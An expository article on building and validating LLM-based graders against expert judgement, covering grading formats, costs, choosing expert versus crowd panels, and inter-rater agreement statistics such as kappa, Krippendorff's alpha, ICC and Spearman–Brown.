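# Aligning automated graders with expert judgement

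## What a model grader is and why experts remain the reference

A model grader is a language model that scores or ranks work, or marks it pass or fail, where the work is usually the output of another AI system. Researchers also call a model grader an "LLM judge" or "autograder". Developers use model graders to compare systems on benchmarks and to supply the reward when they train new ones. Graders are most needed for open-ended work, such as a reply to a patient's question, a legal memo or a summary of hospital notes, where many different answers can be good and no answer key lists them. The standard for such work is still the judgement of qualified people, and how far a grader can be trusted depends on how closely it matches that judgement.

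### What goes in and what comes out

A model grader is an ordinary language model with a prompt that contains the task, the answer under review and instructions on what to look for. The prompt may also include a reference answer or a rubric, which is a list of criteria, usually with points. The model normally returns a short explanation followed by a verdict in a fixed format that a program can extract. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025) built a grader for AI-written summaries of patient records. They gave it the same material as their physician graders: the original notes, the summary and a scoring instrument with nine attributes, including accuracy, thoroughness and stigmatising language. It returned a score for each attribute.

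In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) describe OpenAI's set of tasks from 44 occupations, where the work to grade may be a spreadsheet, a slide deck or an audio file. Their experimental grader opens these files in a computing environment without internet access. They set aside 12 of the 220 public tasks as ungradable, partly because some require finding material online and others running software in languages the environment lacks.

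A reference answer can substantially change a grader's verdict. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare answers to ten maths questions, with each pair shown in both orders. With a plain prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. Telling it to solve the problem first reduced that to 6. When they added a reference solution that GPT-4 had produced separately, the failures fell to 3. GPT-4 could solve at least some of these problems on its own, but a wrong answer in the prompt misled it. Current models are far better at arithmetic, but the same problem may well recur on tasks that are hard for the grader.

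### Three formats

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is all right for a sore knee. It replies, "Better not. Ibuprofen can make you bleed more easily while you are on warfarin. Paracetamol is usually the safer choice."

The simplest format is a single score. Zheng and colleagues wrote a prompt that has the grader rate an answer from 1 to 10, considering its helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. For the warfarin reply, a grader might explain that the advice is correct and clear but lacks detail, and return a 7. This is cheap because it takes only one request per answer. But the prompt doesn't define what a 7 means, and Zheng and colleagues warn that absolute scores are likely to shift when a different model does the grading.

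A rubric checklist breaks the grade into separate decisions. A pharmacist might write the following criteria for the warfarin question, and the grader would mark each as met or unmet:

| Criterion | Points if met | Verdict | Awarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises against combining ibuprofen with warfarin | 5 | Met | 5 |
| Explains that the combination raises the risk of bleeding | 3 | Met | 3 |
| Warns that regular paracetamol can also strengthen warfarin's effect | 3 | Unmet | 0 |
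| Suggests checking with a pharmacist or clinic | 2 | Unmet | 0 |
| Recommends another anti-inflammatory, such as naproxen | −5 | Unmet | 0 |

The reply earns 8 of 13 points, and the checklist shows where it lost the other five. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, uses checklists like this, with criteria from experts. The grader can score the whole list in one request or each criterion in a separate request. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, ran graders both ways and treated separate requests as the primary method, because a good or bad judgement on one criterion can otherwise affect the next. Psychologists call this a halo effect and documented it in human raters long ago.

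In a pairwise comparison, the grader receives two answers and picks the better one or marks a tie. Given the warfarin reply and one that reads "Ibuprofen suits most people; take it with food", the grader should pick the warfarin reply. Because a grader may favour whichever answer comes first, Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison twice with the order swapped and counted a win only when the same answer won both times. Six answers make 15 possible pairs and 20 make 190, so evaluators often compare only some pairs and fit a rating to the results. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes such a procedure for the 220 public GDPval tasks, in which a panel of model graders compares deliverables and the wins and losses become Elo ratings, the system used in chess.

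### From counting words to model graders

Computer grading of prose is much older than language models. In the 1960s Ellis Page, an American educational psychologist, built a program called Project Essay Grade that predicted teachers' marks from features a machine could count, such as essay length and word length. Researchers in machine translation later compared a system's output with a human reference instead. BLEU, from 2002, measures how many short word sequences in a translation also occur in reference translations. ROUGE, from 2004, similarly measures how much of a reference summary reappears in a system's summary.

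Such measures are cheap to run and repeatable, and for some questions an even cruder check is enough. A program can compare an answer about a company's third-quarter earnings with the correct number, or run code against tests. But *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for engineers, notes that checks for fixed strings fail on valid variations that do not match the expected pattern. A good legal memo can be worded in many ways, so it has no fixed pattern to check against.

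The failures of word overlap are harder to notice, because it still produces a number. Suppose the reference is "Do not take ibuprofen with warfarin, because the combination raises the risk of bleeding." The chatbot's reply gives the same advice, but only 4 of its 20 words appear in the reference. The answer "Take ibuprofen with warfarin, because the combination lowers the risk of bleeding" is dangerous, yet 11 of its 12 words match, most of them in the right order. Croxford and colleagues report the same problem with clinical summaries. In their earlier medical work, ROUGE and a related measure, BERTScore, correlated poorly with human evaluations and were insensitive to factual accuracy, coherence and clinical relevance. A good summary also combines information in new words, so a better synthesis of the notes may have fewer matching words. RAND, the American research institute, likewise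 concluded that traditional automatic metrics fail on open-ended tasks that need a rubric.

Model graders became common after Zheng and colleagues published their MT-Bench study in 2023. MT-Bench consists of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, from roleplay to coding. Six models answered the questions, then GPT-4 and 58 people compared the answers in pairs. The people cast about 3,000 votes. The researchers defined agreement as the chance that two randomly chosen graders pick the same winner on a random question. GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, and people agreed with each other 81%. Later work cites GPT-4's agreement with people in this study as "over 80%".

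Both percentages leave out ties, which removed about a third of the votes. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time and people agreed with each other 63% of the time, where random choice would give 33%. Agreement also rose from about 70% when the two models being compared were closely matched to nearly 100% when they were very unequal. The study therefore showed that GPT-4 could stand in for another person from the same pool when judging general chat, with answers that often differed plainly in quality. It did not test whether a model can stand in for a pharmacist or a tax lawyer.

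### Preferences and professional standards

MT-Bench measured what people like. Its 58 graders were mostly graduate students, whom the researchers counted as experts because they were more skilled than average crowd workers. The companion website, Chatbot Arena, opened the judging to anyone, letting visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. A grader built on such votes is meant to match the general preferences of ordinary users, which much of the literature calls "human values" or "human preferences".

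A profession has its own standards, or "domain expectations". *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), an ethnographic study of development teams, notes that expert input is especially valuable in specialised fields because it aligns a model's output with professional standards. These standards overlap with what lay users want, since patients and pharmacists both dislike false statements, but the two differ on points a layperson cannot check. Most patients would be happy with the warfarin reply, which is short, friendly and accurate in what it says. A pharmacist would notice that it lacks a caution about regular paracetamol, and might fail it for that reason.

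Some evidence suggests that a model's grades can rise much faster than its knowledge. Zheng and colleagues trained a small model, LLaMA-7B, on about 3,000 selected conversations. Its average MT-Bench grade from GPT-4 more than doubled, from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10, but its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. The model had learned a style that GPT-4, and probably people too, preferred, and very little else. That may be a real improvement for a chat product, but anyone who grades medical advice or legal work should want a grader that can distinguish style from substance, which means checking its grades against expert judgement.

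### Why the reference is expert judgement

Experts remain the reference largely because open-ended professional work has no independent test of quality. In law, *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that winning is a poor measure of a brief's quality, because strong briefs lose on bad facts or before an unsympathetic judge, and weak ones win when the law plainly favours their side. A grader that predicted outcomes well might just be recognising strong cases rather than good briefs. Medical advice has a similar problem, since patients can recover after poor advice or decline after good advice.

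One way around this is to produce answers of known quality and check whether a grading method ranks them correctly. Yang and colleagues did this to compare rubrics with pairwise choices, instructing a model to write legal work at three levels, from excellent down to intermediate. They still relied on an expert, an attorney with more than 30 years of practice, to judge whether the differences resembled those in real junior lawyers' work.

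Experts also respond to qualities that are hard to list beforehand. In GDPval, professionals compared unlabelled deliverables from their own occupation and often weighed structure, style, format, aesthetics and relevance as well as correctness. Patwardhan and colleagues trained a model grader for this task, and its agreement with the experts came within about five percentage points of the experts' agreement with one another. They still recommend grading by human experts and do not regard their grader as a full substitute. Anthropic also treats human grading as the gold standard and as the way to calibrate model graders.

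Expert judgement is the reference because the alternatives are worse, but experts can still be wrong. They disagree, sometimes widely, and Yang and colleagues point out that even raters who agree may have converged on surface cues that have little to do with quality.

### What a grade costs

The main reason to replace expert graders is their cost. Patwardhan and colleagues timed their graders with task-monitoring software and found that an expert's first review of a GDPval task took 109 minutes on average. At median wages for the relevant occupations, that comes to $86, or about $47 an hour. They note that these wages probably understate the market rate for their experts, who were recruited for their extensive experience. Doing the task from scratch took 404 minutes and cost $361, so checking the work cost roughly a quarter as much as producing it.

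Expert grading becomes expensive because one review per task is not enough. For the main GDPval results, each model attempted each of the 220 tasks three times and three experts graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took more than an hour on average, so grading a single model took about a working year of expert time. At the first-review rate, this would cost around $170,000, less if graders speed up on tasks they already know and more if they charge what senior professionals usually charge.

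Some experts charge a lot for their time. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) cites a rate of up to $500 an hour for labelling by oncologists. Yang and colleagues valued the time of lawyers at large firms at $1,000 an hour and of lawyers from a data-labelling company at $125. At those rates, the study's 3,069 legal judgements were worth about $48,500, or $16 each, although part of the work was unpaid.

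A model grade costs cents or less. In the study by Croxford and colleagues, clinicians needed about ten minutes per summary, while the best model grader needed 22 seconds and cost 5 cents. Even at the GDPval rate of $47 an hour, ten minutes of a clinician's time costs nearly $8, about 160 times as much. Simple verdicts cost even less in 2026. Rao and Callison-Burch paid between $0.37 and $4.11 per thousand single-criterion verdicts from three low-priced models, so a rubric with 20 criteria would cost at most about 8 cents per answer. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, also from 2026, reports that a grade from the much stronger GPT-6 Astra took two seconds and cost 1.7 cents, compared with 60 cents for three crowdworkers. That ratio is only 35 to 1 because the crowdworkers were not experts.

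These prices are for grading short texts, and a grader that has to open a dozen spreadsheets will use more computation. They also leave out the cost of the expert grades needed to test the grader. For one medical dataset, Unell and colleagues assume that experts cost $500 an hour and take five minutes per item, which puts the cost of 50 expert grades at about $2,080.

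## Deciding whose judgement is the standard

Before paying for expert grades, the builder of a model grader has to decide whose judgement the grader should match. Developers often report that a grader "agrees with humans" at a certain rate, but that rate has no clear meaning unless they say who those humans were. Two groups of people can grade the same work in unrelated ways, in which case a grader can't match both.

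### One grader, two panels

The best evidence for this comes from news summaries. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) collected 1,600 summaries, one from each of 16 AI systems for each of 100 news articles. A panel of three experts who had written papers on summarisation graded every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Five crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, also graded each summary on the same scales. The crowdworkers had strong approval records and earned about $12 an hour. The experts' average grades had almost no correlation with the crowdworkers' average grades.

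Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, had Qwen2.5, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, grade all 1,600 summaries and correlated its scores with each panel's average grades. A correlation of 1 means two sets of grades rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Quality | Grader and experts | Grader and crowd | Experts and crowd |
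|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The same grader scores have an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowd across the four qualities. A developer could truthfully publish either number as the grader's agreement with humans.

The experts were just as bad as the grader at predicting the crowd's grades, so a weak grader does not explain the poor agreement with the crowd. Larger models did not predict the crowd's grades any better. Narayanan tested six sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. As size increased, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, with a dip along the way, while the correlation with the crowd stayed between 0.02 and 0.05.

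Qwen2.5 was already old by 2026, but newer models show much the same pattern. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) graded the same summaries with Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which also falls when a grader is too harsh or too lenient overall. On coherence, consistency and relevance, both graders' agreement with the experts was between 0.47 and 0.65, while the crowd's was between −0.35 and 0.06.

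Fluency was the exception, where the crowd and both graders scored below zero. The experts had given 86% of the summaries full marks for fluency, but the graders marked most of them down. One likely reason is that the prompt told the graders to look for capitalisation errors, and every summary in the dataset is in lower case. The experts evidently did not mark summaries down for this. A grader can therefore follow the written criteria faithfully and still miss what its panel cared about.

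### Reliable grades can be the wrong grades

The crowdworkers' grades were too consistent with one another to be careless or mostly noise. Narayanan found that, on every quality, one crowdworker's grades correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four. On relevance, the crowdworkers predicted one another slightly better than the experts predicted one another.

Grades are reliable if they are consistent across raters, but they are valid only if they measure the intended quality. The standard correction for noisy human grades divides the observed correlation by the square root of the panel's reliability, to estimate what the correlation would be if the panel's grades had no noise. It deals only with reliability, so it cannot be used to detect a poor choice of panel. The crowd's coherence grades have a reliability of 0.83, whose square root is 0.91, so the correction raises a correlation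 of 0.030 to only 0.033.

Choosing a panel by how well its members agreed with each other could have led to the wrong panel. In the first round of grading for *SummEval*, Fabbri and colleagues measured an alpha of 0.49 among the crowdworkers and 0.41 among the experts.

Agreement between model graders can mislead in the same way. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a pilot study in astronomy, people and models labelled the same 90 items. The models agreed with one another at a kappa of about 0.6, where 0 is chance agreement, but this was three times the level supported by comparison with the human labels. The people agreed with each other at only 0.17, so the task was hard or badly defined, which the models' agreement alone would not have shown.

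If the crowdworkers were consistent, they must have been responding to something. To find out what, Narayanan measured how much of the variation in the grades depends on which system wrote the summary. The statistic is called eta squared:

η² = Σ n_g (m_g − m)² / Σ (y_i − m)²

Here y_i is the grade of a single summary, m is the average of all the grades, m_g is the average for system g, and n_g is the number of summaries from that system. If every system has the same average, η² is 0. If each system's summaries all get the same grade, but that grade differs between systems, η² is 1. The same calculation works with articles in place of systems. Random grades would also produce small differences between groups, so η² needs to be compared with the value expected by chance.

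| Source of the grades | Variation explained by system | Variation explained by article |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.009 | 0.062 |
| Experts | 0.18–0.34 | 0.05–0.23 |
| Crowdworkers | 0.006–0.012 | 0.11–0.16 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 0.32–0.45 | 0.13–0.18 |

The crowd's grades carry no detectable information about which system wrote a summary, so they are no use for ranking summarisation systems, which is what the benchmark is for. The grades do depend on the article. A crowdworker might, for instance, have given higher grades to all 16 summaries of a football report than to all 16 summaries of a court case. Narayanan could not determine which features of the articles mattered.

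This test needs no new grades, so a builder can run it on any panel that has graded several systems on the same tasks. Passing it is not enough, though, because the systems' summaries also differed a good deal in length, and a panel that simply rewarded length would pass.

### Different people or different procedures

Narayanan warns against concluding that crowdworkers are poor graders. Both panels had the same instructions, but the crowdworkers graded once, alone, while the experts graded in two rounds. In the second round, the experts could see their colleagues' grades and reviewed any of their own that differed from a colleague's by more than two points. This raised their alpha from 0.41 to 0.71, though Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge that the second round could have pulled the grades towards the first-round average. Some of the gap between the panels may therefore come from the second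 round and not from the experts' training, but separating the two effects would take new data.

Machine translation offers a partial check, because researchers there had professionals and crowdworkers use the same scale. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) regraded translations from the 2020 round of WMT, an annual competition between translation systems that also included human translations. In the official Chinese-to-English results, crowdworkers' grades put one human translation last of the nine entries they graded. Freitag and colleagues had both crowdworkers and professional translators grade ten entries from 0 to 6. That human translation came seventh with the crowdworkers and second with the professionals, behind only the other human translation.

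From English to German, the crowdworkers ranked two human translations highest. They ranked a third, which linguists had worded freely, below two machine translation systems, while the professionals ranked it above all the systems. Freitag and colleagues think that crowdworkers favour literal translations because these are easier to check. The comparison is imperfect because three professionals but only one crowdworker graded each segment, so the crowd's averages are noisier. Neither group discussed its grades in a second round, so that cannot explain the difference.

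Earlier work by Castilho and colleagues supports this. In 2017 they found that crowdworkers graded machine translations higher than professionals did and corrected very little in them, according to *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020). The crowdworkers may not have noticed the subtler faults.

Freitag and colleagues also had a group of professionals mark each error, giving five points to most major errors and one to most minor ones. Most automatic metrics matched the resulting ranking better than the competition's own human grades did. *SummEval* also found that a machine came closer to the experts than other people did.

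### Lay users and experts

An early test in health care gave the opposite result. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) recruited ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. The experts in each field read 25 questions and picked the better of two answers to each, one from GPT-4o and one from GPT-3.5. GPT-4, serving as the model grader, made the same comparisons, as did ten lay users per field. Guessing would give 50% agreement.

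| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |
| Grader with experts | 64% | 60% |
| Grader with experts, when told to act as an expert | 68% | 64% |
| Grader with lay users | 80% | 80% |
| Grader with lay users, when told to act as an expert | 76% | 76% |

The grader agreed with lay users more often than with the experts, and more often than the experts agreed with each other. Telling it to act as an expert slightly raised its agreement with the experts and lowered its agreement with lay users. All the grader's agreement rates are multiples of four percentage points, which suggests that each of the 25 questions counted once. If so, the instruction changed the outcome on only one question per field, and without it the grader agreed with lay users on four or five more questions than with the experts. These are small numbers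 on which to base a claim about whole professions, and GPT-4 is far behind the graders of 2026.

The written explanations are more informative than the percentages. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it told the reader what condition they probably had based on a couple of vague symptoms. The experts pointed out several serious problems like this that the grader did not mention. The grader also tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer, while psychologists worried that too much detail could overwhelm a client.

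A grader agreed more with experts on news summaries but more with lay users on diet. Szymanski and colleagues suspect that developers had trained the models mostly on lay users' preferences. Another possible explanation is that faults in a summary are easier to find because the grader can check it against the article, whereas only someone who already knows the subject can spot a false claim about carbohydrates. These experiments don't directly support either explanation. A builder cannot assume that a grader will agree more with either group and has to check on the task at hand.

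Lay users can miss a problem even when someone tells them what to look for. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied AI replies to people who had described their troubles on Reddit, and distinguished soothing the writer from endorsing the writer's view of events. If someone writes that a friend cancelled dinner and obviously doesn't respect them, "That sounds hurtful" soothes them, while "You're right, she doesn't respect you" endorses their view.

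GPT-5.6 answered each of about 3,000 posts three times: with no assigned role, as a friend and as a therapist. It endorsed the writer's explanation of events 13 percentage points more often as a friend than as a therapist. Two raters with clinical training then checked 60 of the replies against a checklist, and 94 lay adults used a simplified version to grade a set that included those 60, with about three people per reply. Both clinical raters found endorsement in the same 30 instances, and the lay majority caught 18 of them. Lay raters also considered the friend and the therapist about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4, so a grader trained on their ratings would have learned little preference for either.

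With only 30 instances, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The expert standard was not very reliable either, since the two clinical raters agreed on endorsement with a kappa of only 0.40. But the 30 instances were the ones they agreed on, presumably the clearer ones, and lay raters still missed 12.

In creative writing, it is harder to say that lay readers are missing something. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), AI models and human writers, nearly all from graduate writing programmes, imitated 50 well-known authors. In blind comparisons, expert readers preferred the human passages 82.7% of the time when the models had only a prompt. Lay readers preferred the AI passages. They tended to mention flow and clarity, while the experts discussed narrative voice, imagery and the inner life of the characters. Once the models had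 been trained on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI passages 62% of the time.

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) also has 28 expert readers from writing programmes, so it is probably not independent evidence. Its experts agreed with each other on the quality of the writing at a kappa of 0.41, and its general readers at 0.08. The *SummEval* crowd shared a standard, though the wrong one for the benchmark, but these general readers barely shared one, so a grader that matched their average would match hardly any of them. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) attributes the conflict between expert and lay verdicts on AI stories to readers weighting the same features of a text differently.

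### When people want different things

Training gives an expert authority on only some questions. A pharmacist knows whether a painkiller is safe to take with warfarin, and a patient's opinion does not change the answer. But the patient may have as good a claim to decide how blunt the warning should be, or how much worry is acceptable for the sake of completeness. Chi and colleagues make a similar point about endorsement. The clinical raters could recognise it better than lay people, but endorsing the view of someone who really was treated unfairly may be right.

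When people value different things, the builder of an automated grader can pool their grades, model each group separately, or let an accountable body set the standard.

Pooling takes the least effort and evens out the quirks of individual raters. It also produces a single grade, which is often what the builder needs. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of 70 works, accepts that combining people's preferences can be useful when a system must choose one action.

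An average can hide disagreement completely. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) gives the example of a Reddit comment that four men and four women graded for offensiveness on a five-point scale. The two groups had the same average, but all the men chose the second or third point, whereas two of the women found the comment not offensive at all and one found it very offensive. Wu and Bodhwani describe a worse, hypothetical case in which 80% of one half of the population prefer option A and 20% of the other half do. A model that swaps the two halves' preferences still predicts the overall figure of 50% perfectly.

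A pool's judgement also depends on who is in it, and a grader can favour some groups' judgements even when the prompt names no group. Occhipinti and colleagues tested 23 open-weight graders on politeness, intimacy and offensiveness, using more than 43,000 human judgements. When the prompt named no group, the graders matched White and college-educated annotators best.

Modelling each group keeps this information. A grader could predict how a particular group would grade an answer, or how grades would vary across a whole population. The builder could then see when a reply suits most patients but offends some of them. This takes a lot of data, because each division by age, sex or religion leaves fewer people per group, and the estimates soon become unreliable.

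Occhipinti and colleagues found that telling a grader to answer as a member of a group can make its grades less like that group's. Prompting models with the usual instruction training to judge as a Black annotator moved their grades further from those of real Black annotators, mainly on offensiveness. Black annotators rated comments as more offensive than average by 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the prompt raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet the prompt to judge as a woman raised the models' ratings by 0.039. The models were apparently applying a stereotype. The prompts did improve the grades of models without instruction training for every group, but those models were worse graders to begin with. The researchers advise against using such prompts as a substitute for recruiting people from the groups concerned.

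*Demographic Pluralism* (2026) describes a more careful method, which starts from population statistics and represents several points of view within each group. But if a grader returns a separate grade for each of five groups, someone still has to decide whether the answer passes. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) observes that even methods designed to include more viewpoints have to define which ones are acceptable.

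The argument for an accountable body is that if someone has to draw the line anyway, it should be someone whom the people affected can identify and challenge. For medicines advice this might be a hospital committee or a professional regulator, and for questions that concern everyone, a panel of citizens. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) discusses Collective Constitutional AI, a 2024 project in which Huang and colleagues drew up principles for a model through public deliberation. The resulting model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on standard benchmarks.

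That is encouraging, but it does not show that the public would accept the model's decisions, or that a grader built this way would apply the principles as their drafters intended. Such a body is also slow. A profession may protect its own habits, and a citizens' panel can outvote the minority with the most at stake. Written principles never cover every case, so individual people still have to grade the difficult ones.

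For most professional work, it seems best to combine judgements from different groups. An accountable body can set the requirements on safety and accuracy, and qualified experts can judge whether an answer meets them. On tone and other matters of preference, the builder can ask the people who will use the answers, and report each group's grades separately where the groups differ. The builder can safely pool grades when the differences look like noise, but can judge this only after looking at the separate grades.

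### What to record

Anyone who relies on the grader later will need to know which of these choices the builder made. A record for a grader of medication advice might look like this:

| Choice | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Who graded | Five practising pharmacists, three from hospitals and two from high-street pharmacies, with how the builder recruited them |
| What they judged | Whether a patient could safely act on the answer without further advice |
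| Procedure | Independent grades, then a discussion of large differences, with both sets of grades on file |
| Purpose of the grades | Ranking six chatbots, with a check that the grades differ between chatbots by more than chance |
| How the grades were combined | Median of the five pharmacists |
| Matters of preference | Patients grade tone separately, with results by age group |
| Who owns the standard | The hospital's medicines committee, which reviews it every year |

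The builder should also keep every individual grade, with codes for the rater and their panel. If the builder merges the grades and discards the originals, nobody can check whether the panels disagreed. Keeping them takes little effort, but few datasets allow two panels to be compared item by item. Narayanan examined 13 datasets used to validate graders, looking for others that would allow this comparison, and only *SummEval* had everything needed. Several of the others had a single group of raters, and some were published with only combined grades or without the raters who disagreed most.

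## Measuring how far the experts agree

After choosing a panel, the builder measures how closely its members agree. If a model grader agrees with an expert 75% of the time, nobody can tell whether that is good without knowing how often two experts agree. Measuring this requires a small experiment, in which at least two experts grade the same answers without seeing each other's grades, and a statistic to summarise the result.

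### Agreement beyond luck

Suppose two pharmacists each pass or fail the same 100 chatbot answers, with these results:

| | Second pharmacist passes | Second pharmacist fails |
|---|---|---|
| First pharmacist passes | 70 | 10 |
| First pharmacist fails | 10 | 10 |

Percent agreement is the share of answers that both pharmacists grade the same way, here 70 + 10 out of 100, or 80%. It is easy to understand, but it includes agreement by chance. Each pharmacist passes 80 answers. If each passed 80% of answers at random, they would both pass 64% (0.8 × 0.8) and both fail 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so they would agree on 68%.

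Cohen's kappa measures how far two graders get from chance agreement towards perfect agreement:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. For the pharmacists, κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. κ is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement, and negative when graders agree less often than expected by chance.

Kappa depends heavily on how common each grade is. If the pharmacists had both passed 40 answers and both failed 40, they would still agree on 80%, but chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.6. If they had both passed 80 and never failed the same answer, kappa would be −0.11. That low value is fair when the purpose is to find bad answers, because the pharmacists never agreed on one. But when failures are rare, kappa can be close to zero even though the graders almost always agree, which statisticians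 call the kappa paradox. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters applied a checklist to extracts from medical records and agreed 97% of the time on one item, but kappa for that item was only 0.027.

*Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025) describes an alternative to kappa, Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and stays closer to percent agreement when one grade dominates. The two pharmacists' grades give a kappa of 0.375 but an AC1 of 0.71, so a builder should publish the whole table, or at least the percent agreement and the pass rates alongside kappa.

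The usual verbal labels for kappa are also arbitrary. On a widely used scale, anything from 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". *Evaluating inter-rater reliability* reports that McHugh considered this too generous for clinical laboratories and called 0.60 to 0.79 only "moderate". In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026), three management experts who checked 15 decision tasks had a kappa of 0.731, which is substantial on the first scale and moderate on McHugh's. They agreed on 82.2% of paired judgements, hardly more than the pharmacists, yet their kappa was almost twice as high. Their kappa and percentage agreement together imply a chance agreement of about 34%, roughly what three equally common categories would produce.

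Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between grades of the same answer, and D_e is the average disagreement between grades drawn at random from all the grades. The pharmacists differ on 20% of answers, while two grades drawn at random from their 200 would differ 32.2% of the time, so alpha is 0.378. On a numerical scale, researchers usually square the differences, so a disagreement between 5 and 1 counts 16 times as much as one between 5 and 4. Alpha works for any number of graders and allows for missing grades, so it suits a panel whose members each grade only some of the answers. Social scientists conventionally look for an alpha of at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.8.

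The intraclass correlation, or ICC, divides up the variation in the grades:

ICC = V_answers / (V_answers + V_graders + V_error)

V_answers is the variance from real differences between answers, V_graders is the variance from some experts being harsher than others, and V_error is the remaining variance. With a pass counted as 1 and a fail as 0, the pharmacists' ICC is about 0.38, almost the same as their kappa and alpha.

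The ICC has several versions, and Geijer and colleagues warn that a value is impossible to interpret unless the researchers say which one they used. One choice is between consistency and absolute agreement. If one expert gives three answers 8, 6 and 4 and a second gives them 6, 4 and 2, the ICC for consistency is 1, because the second always grades two points lower. The ICC for absolute agreement is only 0.67. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen write in *Intraclass correlation* (2019) that a gap between the two values indicates a systematic difference between raters. That difference does no harm when the grades are used only to rank chatbots, but with a pass mark of 5, these two experts disagree about whether the second answer passes. An ordinary correlation would also be 1 here, which is why Geijer and colleagues advise against using it to measure agreement.

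The ICC also depends on which answers the experts grade. If the quality of the answers has a variance of 4 and the graders' errors have a variance of 1, the ICC is 0.8. If the answers are more similar in quality, with a variance of 1, and the error variance stays the same, the ICC falls to 0.5. The experiment should therefore use the same mix of good and bad answers that the model will grade in practice.

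### From one expert to a panel

Averaging several experts' grades makes the reference more reliable. In *The Nature of Essay Grades in Law School*, Klein and Hart (1968) had 16 law schools set the same one-hour question in their contracts exams. The professor at each school sent in five answers, and the professors then graded all 80 on a five-point scale. The ICC was 0.58 for a single professor's grades, but the average of all the professors' grades had a reliability of 0.96.

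The Spearman–Brown formula connects the two numbers. If one grader's reliability is r, the reliability of the average of k graders is:

R = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

To see why, set the total variance of one expert's grades to 1. Differences between the answers contribute r of this variance, and the grader contributes the remaining 1 − r. Averaging k independent grades leaves the variance from the answers unchanged and divides the variance from the graders by k. The reliability is then r / (r + (1 − r)/k), which is the same formula rearranged.

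*SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, reports 17 professors. With k = 17 and r = 0.58, the formula gives 9.86 / 10.28, or 0.96. It also gives 0.96 for 16 professors, so the discrepancy in the count doesn't matter. The match is reassuring, but it is a weak test because both reliabilities come from the same grades and probably the same statistical model.

The formula is more useful for deciding how many experts to hire. The table applies it to the law professors and to the two pharmacists, using their kappa of 0.375 as the reliability of one grader.

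| Experts per answer | Law professors | Pharmacists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| 17 | 0.96 | 0.91 |

For the professors, going from one grader to three raises reliability by 0.23, and adding another seven raises it by only 0.12. A first review in GDPval cost $86. At that price, the two extra graders would add $172 per answer, and the next seven would add $602.

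The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that the graders' errors are independent. If all the experts share a bias, averaging won't remove it, and the panel's grades will be reliable but partly wrong. The professors' average grades correlated at 0.56 with the length of the answer and 0.25 with the quality of the handwriting. Longer answers may well contain more law, but rewarding neat handwriting is harder to defend. The average grades of two laymen correlated at 0.63 with the professors' average, so some of what the professors rewarded was visible without legal training.

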